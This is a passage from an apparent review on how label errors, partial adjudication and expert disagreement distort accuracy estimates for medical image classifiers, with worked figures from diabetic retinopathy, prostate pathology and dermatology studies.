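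Subtil and colleagues, who are less categorical, compared discrepant analysis with several other ways of handling an imperfect reference, including trusting it as it stands, and were surprised to find discrepant analysis preferable in some scenarios. Which method gives the more accurate estimate depends on how many errors the two tests share. In FDA's example, the tests share seven errors and disagree on only nine people, so rechecking the disagreements makes the estimate worse. If the older test makes many errors but shares few with the new one, rechecking removes most of the distortion and leaves a small upward bias.

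Some studies recheck disputed results without introducing the bias. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, retested disputed specimens where enough fluid remained and reported the results, but left the sensitivity and specificity unchanged. Readers can see that some of the apparent errors were not errors by the new test, without having to assume that all the agreements were correct.

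Retinal screening studies still recheck only the cases where the software and the human grader disagree. In the Spanish study *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, an ophthalmologist reviewed 328 examinations that the software had flagged for referral but a family doctor had graded as mild. The ophthalmologist agreed with the software on 306 of them (93%). The corresponding figure in Lifeline Express was 5.2%.

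Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the cases. The Spanish team picked examinations in which the doctor had already seen some disease, while Wang and colleagues sampled all the photographs that only the algorithm had flagged, most of which were healthy. A rate from one kind of disagreement can't be applied to another, let alone to cases where doctor and software agree.

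### One photograph in a thousand

As a remedy, the FDA recommends rechecking all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements with the best available method, then weighting the results to represent everyone tested. In the Thai screening study, rechecking a sample of this kind lowered the algorithm's estimated sensitivity by more than ten percentage points.

Wang and colleagues rechecked some photographs on which the graders and the algorithm agreed, but they mention this only among the study's limitations and left the results out of their correction. Of 200 photographs that both had called referable, five (2.5%) had the wrong label, as did one (0.1%) of 1,000 that both had called non-referable. The researchers argued that correcting these groups was unlikely to change the algorithm's estimated performance much because the groups contain so many photographs.

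Even a small error rate is a concern in the non-referable group because the group is so large. An error rate of one in a thousand among its 632,457 photographs would mean that both the graders and the algorithm missed 632 cases of referable DR. The published correction leaves the algorithm with 3,396 misses, so these would add almost a fifth. In the other group, an error rate of 2.5% among 36,401 photographs would turn 910 correct detections into false alarms. With both changes, the algorithm would find 38,481 of 42,509 referable photographs, a sensitivity of 90.5%.

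That estimate depends heavily on a single photograph. If the 1,000 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 0.003% to 0.56%, which corresponds to between 16 and about 3,500 shared misses.

| Labels used for scoring | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original labels | 79.6% | 91.6% |
| Disagreements corrected | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Agreements corrected too, 16 shared misses | 91.9% | 92.0% |
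| Agreements corrected too, 632 shared misses | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| Agreements corrected too, 3,516 shared misses | 84.8% | 91.9% |

Even in the last row, the original labels understated the algorithm's sensitivity by five points. If the ophthalmologists' grades are right, errors in a small share of the labels made the algorithm look worse than it was. The size of this effect is far less certain than the published figure of 12.5 points suggests.

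More adjudication could narrow the range if the ophthalmologists chose different photographs. They regraded 3,590 disputed photographs and 1,200 undisputed ones. If they had instead checked 10,000 photographs that both sides called non-referable and found ten errors, the estimated sensitivity would lie between about 89.4% and 91.2%. Wang and colleagues advise other screening programmes to recheck about 5% of the disagreements. That would measure the least important source of uncertainty and would not count the referable cases that both sides missed.

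The small recheck also allows a rough test of whether the graders' errors were related to the algorithm's. With the agreements included, about 15% of the positive labels are wrong. If those errors were independent of the algorithm's, an algorithm with a true sensitivity of 90.5% should have a measured sensitivity of 78.2%, close to the 79.6% the researchers found. In Google's adjudication study, the same assumption greatly overstated the harm. The difference may arise because many of the photographs that Lifeline Express mislabelled showed myopic or normal eyes, which the algorithm could classify confidently, while Google's panel had disputed faint lesions.

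### The gap between the laboratory and the clinic

Wang and colleagues investigated why an algorithm performed worse in a screening programme than in earlier laboratory tests, where its sensitivity was 92.5% and its specificity 98.5%. They report that correcting the labels cut the gap in sensitivity from 12.9 points to 0.4, and describe this as enhancing the algorithm's sensitivity. But the correction changed only the estimate of the algorithm's sensitivity, not its answers. When cases where the algorithm and the original label agreed are included, the remaining gap is about two points, or nearly eight if cases missed by both are as common as the confidence interval allows.

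The gap in specificity shrank only from 6.9 points to 6.4. After correction, the algorithm still raises 54,896 false alarms, and 58% of the photographs it flags are not referable. The ophthalmologists confirmed that the graders were right about nearly all of these, so label errors can't explain the gap. The cameras, photograph quality or mix of patients may have differed from those in the laboratory tests. The laboratory figures also belong to an earlier version of the algorithm, which the researchers had since retrained with a different network design.

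The two gaps may also be connected, because an algorithm that is worse at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones can still match its old sensitivity by flagging more photographs. The AUC was 0.955 in the laboratory and 0.927 against the original Lifeline Express labels. The researchers don't give an AUC for the corrected labels, which would have been a fairer comparison with the laboratory result than sensitivity alone.

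## Comparing an algorithm with human graders when humans wrote the labels

Many studies score human graders and an algorithm against the same labels, because a sensitivity of 92% is easier to judge beside the score of a person who read the same photographs. Experts also wrote those labels, so the scores measure agreement with those experts. If one person's grades are the reference standard, that person scores 100% and no algorithm can do better. Some studies conclude that the algorithm matches or beats the experts. If a panel wrote the labels, this means that the algorithm agrees with the panel at least as often as the experts do. Krause and colleagues' finding that their algorithm's kappa equalled the best ophthalmologist's is a claim about agreement with a panel.

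In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, Mermel (2021) argues that researchers should use the terms accuracy, sensitivity and specificity only when the labels come from the best available method or a close substitute. Otherwise they should report agreement with another method. More careful wording helps readers, but the comparison is still unfair if the graders being scored also helped write the labels.

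### How an English patient gets a final grade

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) compared eight commercial systems on 1.2 million images from 202,886 visits to North East London's screening programme in 2021 and 2022. None of the systems had been trained on these images, and the companies never saw the human grades.

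The reference standard was the final human grade for the patient's worse eye. England uses the same R0 to R3 scale as Lifeline Express, and adds M1 if there is maculopathy, meaning diabetic damage to the macula. Any of R2, R3 or M1 makes a patient referable. Taylor and Widdowson (2015), in *The management of grading quality*, the programme's guidance for its staff, describe up to four stages of grading:

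1. A primary grader reads every patient's photographs. If they are clear and show no DR or other disease that needs referral, this reading can be final.
2. A secondary grader reads the photographs of every patient in whom the primary grader found DR, and of at least 10% of the others.
3. An arbitration grader decides if the first two disagree.
4. A referral outcome grader, who is an ophthalmologist or a senior grader, makes the final decision on patients who appear to have referable disease.

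A patient whom the primary grader calls healthy therefore has only about a one in ten chance of a second reading. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, calls this problem differential verification bias, in which researchers establish the true condition of different patients in different ways and the error can go in either direction. If the primary grader misses a case and nobody rereads it, the grader's own reading becomes the label. The grader is then scored as correct, and software that finds the case is scored as raising a false alarm.

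Suppose that 1,000 patients have referable DR. The primary graders recognise it in 850, grade 50 as mild and call 100 healthy. The senior graders review all 50 mild cases but only 10 of the 100 called healthy, and they correct every mistake they see. The final grades then list 910 referable patients, so the primary graders' measured sensitivity is 850/910, or 93.4%, instead of 85%. Software that detects 95% of each group still has a measured sensitivity of 95%, so its lead over the primary graders shrinks from 10 points to less than two. The software also flags about 86 of the 90 patients still labelled healthy, and these are counted as false positives.

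This is incorporation bias, which probably also inflated the specialists' scores in Google's adjudication study. Here it benefits the graders being compared with the software. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of studies of a blood test for infection in newborns, found that in 10 of 18 studies the comparison test likewise helped to determine which babies counted as infected. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison favours the primary graders.

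The English programme has to allow for a similar effect when it monitors its own graders. PHE Screening's *Diabetic eye screening software* (2016) explains that the software's agreement table for a secondary grader leaves out cases in which that grader's reading became the final grade. When both graders choose R1 (mild DR), for example, the case counts as an agreement for the primary grader but doesn't appear in the secondary grader's table. Secondary graders therefore always show lower agreement than primary graders, even if they are just as good.

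### How the primary graders scored

The eight systems' sensitivity for referable DR ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. As Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Chambers show in the *Supplementary appendix* (2025), 18,620 of the 24,479 referable patients (76%) had mild DR with maculopathy, so this group largely determines the overall scores. Another 3,881 had R2 and 1,978 had R3. The supplement plots the primary graders' results for maculopathy and for all referable DR, and the main paper gives these figures for the more serious grades:

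| Final grade | Primary grader called it referable | Primary grader saw any DR | Range of the eight systems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| R2, moderate to severe | 95.4% | 99.4% | 96.7% to 99.8% |
| R3, proliferative | 95.8% | 98.4% | 95.8% to 99.5% |

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems did as well as or better than primary graders at these grades. That is true of the first column of percentages. But a system's result counted as positive if it detected any DR or could not assess the photographs, so the second column is the closer human equivalent. Only three systems reached the graders' figure in that column for R2, and three reached it for R3, though not the same three. The second column also matters more for safety, because a primary grader who mistakes R2 for mild disease still sends the patient to a secondary grader.

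However, the missing second readings also inflate the graders' figure most in the second column. The primary graders saw no DR in 0.6% of the patients with a final grade of R2, which is about 23 people. If all 23 were found through the 10% sample, about 210 more went unnoticed, and the graders' true figure would be 94.3% instead of 99.4%. This is probably too pessimistic, because some of the 23 may have reached a senior grader for another reason, such as unclear photographs. With the graders at 94.3%, all eight systems would be ahead of them if the systems caught the 210 as often as they caught the rest, but only three would be ahead if they missed all 210.

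Rudnicka and colleagues compared their primary graders with those of another large programme, in South East London. Over about eight years, primary graders called 96.3% of active proliferative disease referable in the researchers' own programme and 96.7% in the South East London one. The researchers took this as a sign that their graders were typical and unlikely to have missed proliferative disease. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow. Both programmes use the same national procedure, so neither would have counted most of the patients whom its primary graders wrongly called healthy.

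The researchers also suggest that software should reach a sensitivity of at least 85%, the quality standard for human graders. Two systems fell short, at 83.7% and 84.2%. But Taylor and Widdowson explain that the programme tests its graders on images chosen because three of its best graders had fully agreed on them. Such a test leaves out many of the borderline photographs found in routine screening, so 85% is easier to reach on the test than against routine final grades.

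The graders also had information that the software lacked, including each patient's visual acuity. In a further analysis, Rudnicka and colleagues counted a patient as positive if the software flagged the photographs or if either eye had an acuity of 6/12 or worse, meaning it had to be 6 metres away to read what a normal eye reads at 12. All eight systems then exceeded 85% sensitivity, ranging from 86.9% to 99.0%. False alarms also increased. The system that had flagged the fewest patients without referable DR went from flagging 13.5% of them to 26.0%.

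### Thirteen Thai graders against one algorithm

In the Thai study, both the algorithm and the human graders helped determine the labels, because most grades they agreed on became the reference without adjudication. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues compared Google's algorithm with 13 people who graded photographs for the national screening programme, one in each health region. The graders were ophthalmologists, nurses or technicians with at least two years' experience. The table shows the results for moderate or worse DR and the researchers' estimate of what full adjudication would have given.

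| | Graders' sensitivity | Algorithm's sensitivity | Graders' specificity | Algorithm's specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Published labels | 73.4% | 96.8% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Estimate for full adjudication | 61.1% | 86.2% | 95.9% | 93.4% |

Both sensitivities fall by more than ten points, but the gap between them grows only from 23 points to 25. When a grader and an algorithm give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, they are either both right or both wrong, so correcting the label adds or removes one correct answer for each and leaves the difference between their totals unchanged. The gap in sensitivity can still change because it also depends on how many photographs are truly referable. Partial adjudication is therefore much better for finding out which of two readers is more accurate than for measuring how accurate either one is.

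The ranking then depends on the specialists who settle the disputes. In Thailand, two retina specialists graded each disputed photograph and revised their grades in turn. If they still disagreed, a senior colleague decided. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues report that most of the disputed photographs were fairly ambiguous, and that the specialists tended to choose referral because the photographs came from a screening programme. This tendency helped the algorithm, because its makers had set it to flag more patients. Some of the graders' apparent misses may therefore be photographs in which they saw the same lesions as the specialists but applied a higher threshold for referral.

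A different cutoff can't explain the whole gap, since the graders also failed to refer 56 of the 398 photographs with proliferative disease (14.1%), while the algorithm missed 18 (4.5%). The least sensitive grader found 41% of the moderate or worse cases in their region and the most sensitive found 91%, so the algorithm's lead depends a great deal on which grader it is compared with.

For macular oedema, the graders' sensitivity was 62.0% and the algorithm's was 95.3%. The researchers estimate that full adjudication would lower these to 49.1% and 87.5%. That correction is less certain, because the paper gives two different figures, 87.5% and 99.1%, for how often the specialists upheld agreed answers on macular oedema.

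### A specialist outside the panel

Chia, Hersch and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, kept the human grader being scored separate from the process that produced the labels. They used photographs of 1,682 eyes of Aboriginal patients with diabetes at a health service in Perth, Australia. A single retina specialist, drawn from a pool of seven, graded the photographs without seeing the algorithm's answers or the reference grades. The algorithm was a later version of the one Google had tested in Thailand.

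A panel of three US-certified retina specialists, with the same certification as the seven in the pool, supplied the reference standard. Each graded every photograph alone. When they disagreed on one, they took turns reviewing it, reading the earlier grades and comments, until all three agreed. They followed this procedure for the whole set, regardless of what the algorithm or the single specialist had answered. The paper doesn't state outright that the pool and the panel had no members in common. The two groups differed in average experience, five years against 3.7, but their ranges overlap, so these figures don't rule out a shared member.

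| | Algorithm's sensitivity | Specialist's sensitivity | Algorithm's specificity | Specialist's specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Moderate or worse DR, or referable macular oedema | 98.0% | 87.1% | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Severe or worse DR, or referable macular oedema | 96.2% | 84.4% | 95.8% | 97.8% |

The algorithm found considerably more disease than the specialist and raised slightly more false alarms. On the five-step scale, its weighted kappa was 0.88 and the specialist's was 0.89. The algorithm tended to grade too high, which lowers kappa as much as grading too low. The results support the conclusion that the algorithm was the more sensitive screening tool, but not that it was better at grading.

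The study also shows how many errors can go uncounted when agreed grades are used as labels. In the category in the table's second row, the algorithm missed eight of 217 eyes, and the specialist missed seven of those eight. If Chia and colleagues had kept the answers on which the algorithm and the specialist agreed as labels, as the Thai researchers did, those seven eyes would have counted as correctly cleared. The algorithm's sensitivity would have risen from 96% to at least 99.5%, and the specialist's from 84% to at least 87%.

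Some of the algorithm's advantage may come from how it was tuned. Google, where several of the researchers worked, had tuned earlier versions on grades that US-certified retina specialists had adjudicated in much the same way. The compared specialist had similar training to the panel but worked alone. The comparison also leaves out 321 eyes that the algorithm, the specialist or the panel marked as ungradable for the first category. When the researchers kept these eyes and treated an ungradable photograph as a reason for referral, sensitivity fell to 93.7% for the algorithm and 74.4% for the specialist. They attribute much of this drop to unclear rules about which photographs are ungradable, since even panels of three specialists often disagree.

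### What a fair comparison requires

The three studies differ most in who influenced the labels.

| | Rudnicka and colleagues, England | Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, Thailand | Chia and colleagues, Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People compared with the software | The programme's primary graders | 13 regional graders | One retina specialist |
| Did their own grades become labels? | Yes, for most patients they called healthy | Yes, where the algorithm agreed | No, unless the specialist also sat on the panel |
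| Did the software's answers affect the labels? | No | Yes | No |
| What did other people read? | All patients with DR and about 10% of the rest | Disputes over referable disease and 5% of agreements | Every photograph |

The labels should come from people who are not being scored and cannot see any of the answers being tested. They should read every photograph or, if that costs too much, all the disputed ones and a random sample of the rest, as the FDA recommends.

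The graders and the software also need to be given the same question and the same information, which they weren't in England. Researchers should fix the software's threshold in advance, as Chia and colleagues did, and then compare sensitivity at equal specificity. Otherwise the software can appear better at detecting disease when it only has a lower threshold for referral. To support a claim about experts in general, a study needs several experts, chosen to represent the people who do the grading in practice.

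A panel that reads the same photographs as the software can't show that the software detects disease the photographs don't reveal. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that reads dental X-rays, accepts such labels if the claim is about what experts see in the image and researchers report the result as agreement, but not as proof that software detects the disease itself.

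### Whether agreement is enough for a screening service

Rudnicka and colleagues defend the final grade as a pragmatic choice for testing software under real conditions, and the case for it is strong. A service considering software for the first reading wants to know which of its decisions would change, and the final grade determines what happens to its patients now. Routine grades also exist in large numbers. The researchers needed about 200,000 visits to compare the systems' sensitivity for proliferative disease, the rarest grade, between ethnic groups, and no panel of specialists could regrade 1.2 million images for that purpose.

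Routine records can also show how serious the software's misses were. Among 18,887 patients with a referable final grade and good vision, each system missed between five and 24 whom the programme had urgently referred to an eye hospital for DR. Most of the missed patients went to a local clinic for new photographs within six months. These outcomes are more informative to a service than a sensitivity of 84% or 98%, which counts every referable patient equally.

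But agreement with the current service can't show whether a change is an improvement. If software flags a patient whom the primary grader called healthy, the flag is usually counted as a false alarm under the final grade, even if the software is right. A service that chooses the software with the fewest such disagreements could therefore choose software that misses the same patients as its graders. This matters because Rudnicka and colleagues propose that no human should read the photographs that the software clears.

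A service could test for this by adjudicating a random sample of the patients its primary graders called healthy, including those the software also cleared. It could also compare grades with later treatment records, as Taylor and Widdowson recommend, because a patient with a non-referable result should not develop symptoms and need treatment within a year. Few patients do, but their cases can reveal disease that every grader missed.

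The committee that advises the UK's health services on screening has asked for more than agreement with human graders. An external review for the committee, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (UK NSC, 2021), judged that some but not all systems met the committee's criteria for the test itself, and that its criteria for effectiveness and cost-effectiveness were unmet. To judge effectiveness, the review called for prospective studies that put the software into the screening programme and compare the new procedure with the existing one.

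## Scoring against several experts: prostate, skin and retinal images

Even when several experts have read each image, most studies reduce their answers to one label before scoring a classifier. A grade that three of five experts chose then counts as much as one that all five chose. If a dataset keeps all the experts' answers, researchers can check how much reducing them to one label changes the classifier's score.

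### Six pathologists and the same prostate tissue

Gleason 2019 is a public benchmark for software that grades prostate cancer. Pathologists grade this cancer by the patterns it forms under the microscope. The benchmark labels tissue as benign or as Gleason grade 3, 4 or 5, with 5 the most aggressive. *Learning of Inter-Label Geometric Relationships Using Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that six pathologists, with 1 to 27 years of experience, outlined the graded regions on images of 333 tissue cores from 231 patients. Four annotated every core, while the other two annotated 191 and 92. The reference standard is the majority vote at each pixel.

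Ju and colleagues, who also relabelled the Kaggle photographs, cut the 244 images available to them into overlapping square patches. They then used weighted kappa to compare each pathologist's grades with the majority's.

| Pathologist | Patches | Called benign | Called grade 5 | Kappa with the majority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6,506 | 3% | 9% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 2,422 | 25% | 15% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 6,135 | 13% | 0.2% | 0.85 |
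| 4 | 7,200 | 21% | 0.9% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 7,396 | 13% | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| 6 | 2,060 | 20% | 8% | 0.79 |

Five of the six kappas look respectable, yet Fleiss' kappa for the whole group is only 0.33. Fleiss' kappa measures how often pairs of pathologists agree, beyond chance. If four pathologists call a patch grade 3 and two call it grade 4, four of the six (67%) match the majority, but only 7 of the 15 pairs (47%) agree. Each pathologist also helped to form the majority, which raises the individual kappas. In its usual form, Fleiss' kappa also treats near misses as full disagreements, while weighted kappa gives them partial credit. Fleiss' kappa is the better guide to how much the labels would change if a different pathologist had supplied them.

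Pathologists 1, 3, 4 and 5 read nearly all the same images, but pathologist 1 called far less tissue benign and far more of it grade 5 than the others did. This consistent shift toward higher grades looks like grader bias, and a classifier trained on these labels would learn it.

Ju and colleagues trained classifiers on each pathologist's labels and on the majority labels. The table gives the F1 scores, averaged over the four classes.

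| Training labels | Best F1 during training | F1 at the end of training |
|---|---:|---:|
| One pathologist (average of six models) | 59.0% | 57.7% |
| The six single-pathologist models combined | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| One pathologist, with gaps filled by the model's own predictions | 70.3% | 69.2% |
| The six gap-filled models combined | 82.4% | 78.5% |
| Majority | 81.9% | 80.0% |

The majority-trained model beat the average single-pathologist model by more than 22 points, but better labels explain only part of this, because the majority set was also larger. It had 10,634 patches, while the pathologists' own sets had between 2,060 and 7,396. Letting each model label the patches its pathologist had skipped raised the average F1 by 11 points without any new human grades. Combined, those six models matched the majority-trained model, so single-pathologist labels were useful as long as the pathologists'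 different grading habits could offset one another.

Ju and colleagues call their test labels a golden standard but don't state who supplied them for the prostate images. They were probably majority labels, like the benchmark's own. In that case, the majority-trained model had an advantage because its training and test labels came from the same voting rule. A model that reproduced pathologist 1's grades perfectly would have scored badly, even on patches where pathologist 1 was right. Scoring every model against each pathologist would show how large this advantage was.

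Small differences in these scores mean little. Only 27 of the 2,439 test patches are grade 5, but that grade counts for a quarter of the F1 score. A classifier that finds 18 of the 27 instead of 15, with no false positives, gains about two points overall.

*Robust Medical Image Classification from Noisy Labeled Data* (2022) treats one pathologist's labels as noisy and a statistical consensus of all six as clean. It computes the consensus with an algorithm called STAPLE instead of taking a simple majority. STAPLE estimates how accurate each pathologist is, gives the more accurate ones more weight, recalculates the consensus and repeats. Because it judges accuracy by agreement with the consensus, it reduces the influence of a careless grader, but also of a pathologist who correctly sees something the other five miss.

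### Turning lists of diagnoses into a distribution

Dermatologists shown a photograph of a skin problem often give a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that might explain it. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) combined such lists by weighting each condition by 1 divided by its rank and adding up the weights. The condition with the highest total became the leading diagnosis. Two separate panels of three dermatologists reached the same leading diagnosis in 71% of cases, compared with 58% for two individual dermatologists. A classifier that always matched one panel would therefore score 71% against the other.

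Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, kept the experts' disagreement in the score. They tested four classifiers on 1,939 cases. For each case, at least three dermatologists had listed conditions from a set of 419. In one case, six dermatologists looked at a growth that might have been a haemangioma, a harmless cluster of blood vessels, or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

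1. Each dermatologist's list becomes a ranking, with ties allowed. One put haemangioma first and melanoma level with two other conditions in second place.
2. Each condition gets its weight of 1 divided by its rank, and tied conditions share the weight. Across the six lists, haemangioma receives 33% of the total, melanoma 27%, and six other conditions the remaining 40%.
3. A computer treats these shares as an estimate and draws 1,000 alternative sets of shares scattered around them. A setting called reliability controls the scatter, which narrows as the researchers place more trust in the dermatologists.
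4. In each draw, the condition with the largest share counts as the correct answer. The classifier's score for the case is the fraction of draws in which its three leading diagnoses include that condition.

The usual method stops after the second step and records "haemangioma", although five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma and only four listed haemangioma. Two of the classifiers had haemangioma among their top three diagnoses, so the usual method would give both full marks. With the new method, the one that also listed melanoma scored 0.99 and the other scored 0.52.

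Stutz and colleagues also produced the draws with the Plackett–Luce model, which assumes that a dermatologist lists conditions one at a time, choosing each with a probability proportional to its share among the conditions not yet listed. If haemangioma has a share of 0.5 and melanoma 0.3, the chance of listing haemangioma first and melanoma second is 0.5 × 0.3/(1 − 0.5), or 0.3. The computer then looks for sets of shares that could plausibly have produced the dermatologists' lists. Switching to this model raised the score of the classifier that omitted melanoma from 0.52 to 0.70 on the same case.

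In at least a quarter of the test cases, the leading diagnosis was clearly uncertain. At a medium reliability setting, one classifier's accuracy differed by up to 4% between the most and least favourable draws. Accuracy was typically higher with fixed labels than when averaged over the draws.

When the researchers required each classifier's top two or three diagnoses to match those in the draw exactly, scores fell sharply and the ranking of the four classifiers changed. This requirement is stricter than finding the top diagnosis, so the new ranking isn't due to disagreement between dermatologists alone. But it shows that a classifier chosen for its accuracy on the top diagnosis can list poor alternatives.

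The 4% range probably understates the uncertainty. The computer draws separately for each case, so high and low draws largely cancel out over 1,939 cases. If the dermatologists shared a habit, such as reluctance to write "melanoma", it would push many cases in the same direction, and the range would not account for that. Researchers also have to choose the reliability setting without knowing its correct value.

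The same disagreement affects software that gives a list of diagnoses meant to include the right one at a stated rate. In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Stutz et al. (2023) used voted labels to set the length of such lists for skin photographs, aiming for a rate of 72%. The lists fell short of that target by 10% on average when measured against the experts' own annotations.

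### Three votes for moderate, two for mild

The choice of labels can also reverse a comparison between two classifiers of retinal photographs. Suppose three of five experts grade an eye as moderate and two as mild. One classifier gives a 60% probability of moderate disease and 40% of mild, while another gives 95% and 5%. Both would refer the patient. The table also shows their Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability of moderate disease and the label (1 for moderate, 0 for mild), so lower is better.

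| Labels used for scoring | Credit for answering "moderate" | Brier score at 60% | Brier score at 95% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One expert who chose moderate | 1 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| One expert who chose mild | 0 | 0.36 | 0.903 |
| The majority | 1 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| All five experts | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.363 |

The more confident classifier scores far better against the majority label and clearly worse against the full distribution of expert labels. If only one expert reads the photograph, which classifier scores higher depends on that expert.

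If a different, randomly chosen expert labelled each of many such photographs, the answer "moderate" would match 60% of the labels, the same score it gets against the full distribution. Single grades can therefore give a fair estimate of agreement with a typical expert if many experts share the grading. Against majority labels, "moderate" would score 100%, even though two in five experts disagree with it.

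Stutz and colleagues' method instead estimates the chance that a grade would win a vote among all experts. In its simplest form, with one count per vote and no other assumptions, a three-to-two vote for moderate gives a 69% chance that moderate would also win among all experts. If 50 experts split 30 to 20, that chance would be 92%, although the share voting for moderate would still be 60%. Asking more experts can establish which grade is the most popular even if experts remain just as divided over the photograph.

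*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that on highly uncertain questions, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. If experts split evenly between two grades, another expert will match a randomly chosen expert's label half the time, and so will a coin toss. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* compares nine models on six datasets and recommends reporting results separately for questions with high and low agreement, which makes it easier to tell good classifiers from poor ones. But in retinal screening, the photographs with high agreement are mostly of healthy eyes, so a classifier could score well on them and still do poorly on borderline referrals.

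These comparisons require a dataset that records who gave which answer. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared AI models with individual dermatologists, leaving one dermatologist out of the reference at a time so that none was scored against their own answers. The public dataset had 716 cases with three dermatologists each, and all three had found the images gradable in 318. But the researchers had to reconstruct which diagnoses belonged to which dermatologist, and could do so for only 78 of those cases. These 78 had more diagnoses per case and less confident dermatologists than the 240 left out, so the comparison covers an unusually difficult sample.

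### Five ophthalmologists and the HMADR photographs

In two retinal datasets, HMADR_Clinic (766 photographs) and HMADR_Screening (1,110), five ophthalmologists judged every photograph as referable or not, and each photograph also has an adjudicated label. Researchers used both datasets in 2026 to study how reliable three types of classifier were.

In the clinic set, the number of photographs each ophthalmologist referred ranged from 164 to 267. Each person's total and kappa against the adjudicated labels are enough to calculate their errors and the score a classifier would get against their labels if it matched every adjudicated label.

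| Ophthalmologist | Referred | Adjudicated referrals missed | Extra referrals | Classifier's sensitivity | Classifier's specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 164 | 81 | 0 | 100% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 177 | 69 | 1 | 99.4% | 88.3% |
| 3 | 193 | 58 | 6 | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 243 | 16 | 14 | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 267 | 3 | 25 | 90.6% | 99.4% |

The classifier's answers are the same in every row. It seems to refer too many patients when scored against ophthalmologist 1 and to miss disease when scored against ophthalmologist 5. A developer with only one of these two sets of labels would adjust the threshold in the wrong direction.

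The first three ophthalmologists missed 58 to 81 of the 245 adjudicated referrals while making almost no extra ones. These totals are consistent with either a higher threshold for referral or overlooked lesions. The three form a majority of the five, so a majority vote would repeat any misses they all share.

The 2026 researchers also tested whether classifiers were less certain about the photographs that divided the ophthalmologists. They measured human uncertainty as the standard deviation of the five labels, and classifier uncertainty as the standard deviation of predictions from several trained networks of each type. They then correlated the two measures.

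These measures can differ even when a classifier's output reflects the ambiguity of a photograph. If the ophthalmologists split three to two for referral, the human measure is at its maximum. If every network outputs a 60% probability of referral, matching that split, the model measure is zero because the networks' outputs are identical. A weak correlation would therefore not show that the classifier's output failed to reflect the ambiguity.

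The screening set also has little human disagreement to compare with. The five ophthalmologists voted for referral 287 times in total, so at least 823 of the 1,110 photographs (74%) received no referral votes and therefore have zero human uncertainty. A correlation across the whole set would mostly show whether the networks are steadier on healthy eyes, not whether they identify the cases on which experts disagree.

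### Errors to correct, or uncertainty to keep

Researchers disagree about what to do with conflicting labels. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, treat wrong labels as faults in the dataset. They had several dermatologists confirm suspected problems in six skin-image datasets and estimated how many labels were wrong. If a disagreement comes from an oversight, keeping both answers gives a classifier partial credit for repeating the mistake.

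Stutz and colleagues think most disagreement in their data reflects real uncertainty. They discussed some of the least certain cases with two dermatologists, who blamed missing information or inconclusive photographs far more often than mistakes. The exercise was small and informal, and such uncertain cases may not be typical. Stutz and colleagues also found at least 250 cases in which trusting the dermatologists more hardly raised the certainty, and took this as further evidence of ambiguity. But evenly divided lists would keep certainty low whether the photograph was unclear or some of the dermatologists had been careless.

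Researchers could test whether experts who disagree about an image reach agreement after discussing it. If one expert points out a haemorrhage and the others then recognise it, the others' first grades were errors. Google's five panels of retina specialists usually settled on the same grades, so discussion could probably correct much of the disagreement about retinal photographs.

Some disagreements come from the grading rules rather than the image. For example, the ICDR scale and the Scottish scheme can grade the same eye differently. When graders disagree for this reason, a 60% vote for "moderate" doesn't mean a 60% chance that a lesion is present. Agreeing on a definition would settle the disagreement without further readings.

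Doctors may be able to resolve a disagreement even when a model can predict it from the image. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) trained models to predict which cases doctors would disagree about, then tested them on cases with adjudicated grades. The predictions also helped identify cases where the doctors' individual grades, taken together, differed from the adjudicated grade. Something about these images made them hard to grade, so the disagreements weren't purely random slips, but the adjudicators still settled on an answer.

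A further test, such as a biopsy, can supply information that the photograph lacks, but experts may disagree about the biopsy too. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), a panel of pathologists examined 792 pigmented skin lesions and agreed completely on 424 (53.5%). At least five panel members agreed on 720 (90.9%). For non-invasive melanomas, an early stage of the cancer, the panel was unanimous in only 10 of 73 cases.

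Some researchers leave out the cases their panel can't resolve. For *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six specialists classified skin growths as a cancer or a wart. The researchers excluded three-to-three splits when calculating accuracy for each class, because the true diagnosis remained unclear. This avoids choosing a label arbitrarily but also removes some of the hardest cases from the score.

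Following patients over time can settle some of the remaining cases, especially if a lesion that looked harmless later spreads. It works less well for a suspected early melanoma, because doctors usually remove it, so nobody can observe how it would have developed.

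## Noise-tolerant training, automatic cleaning and selective regrading

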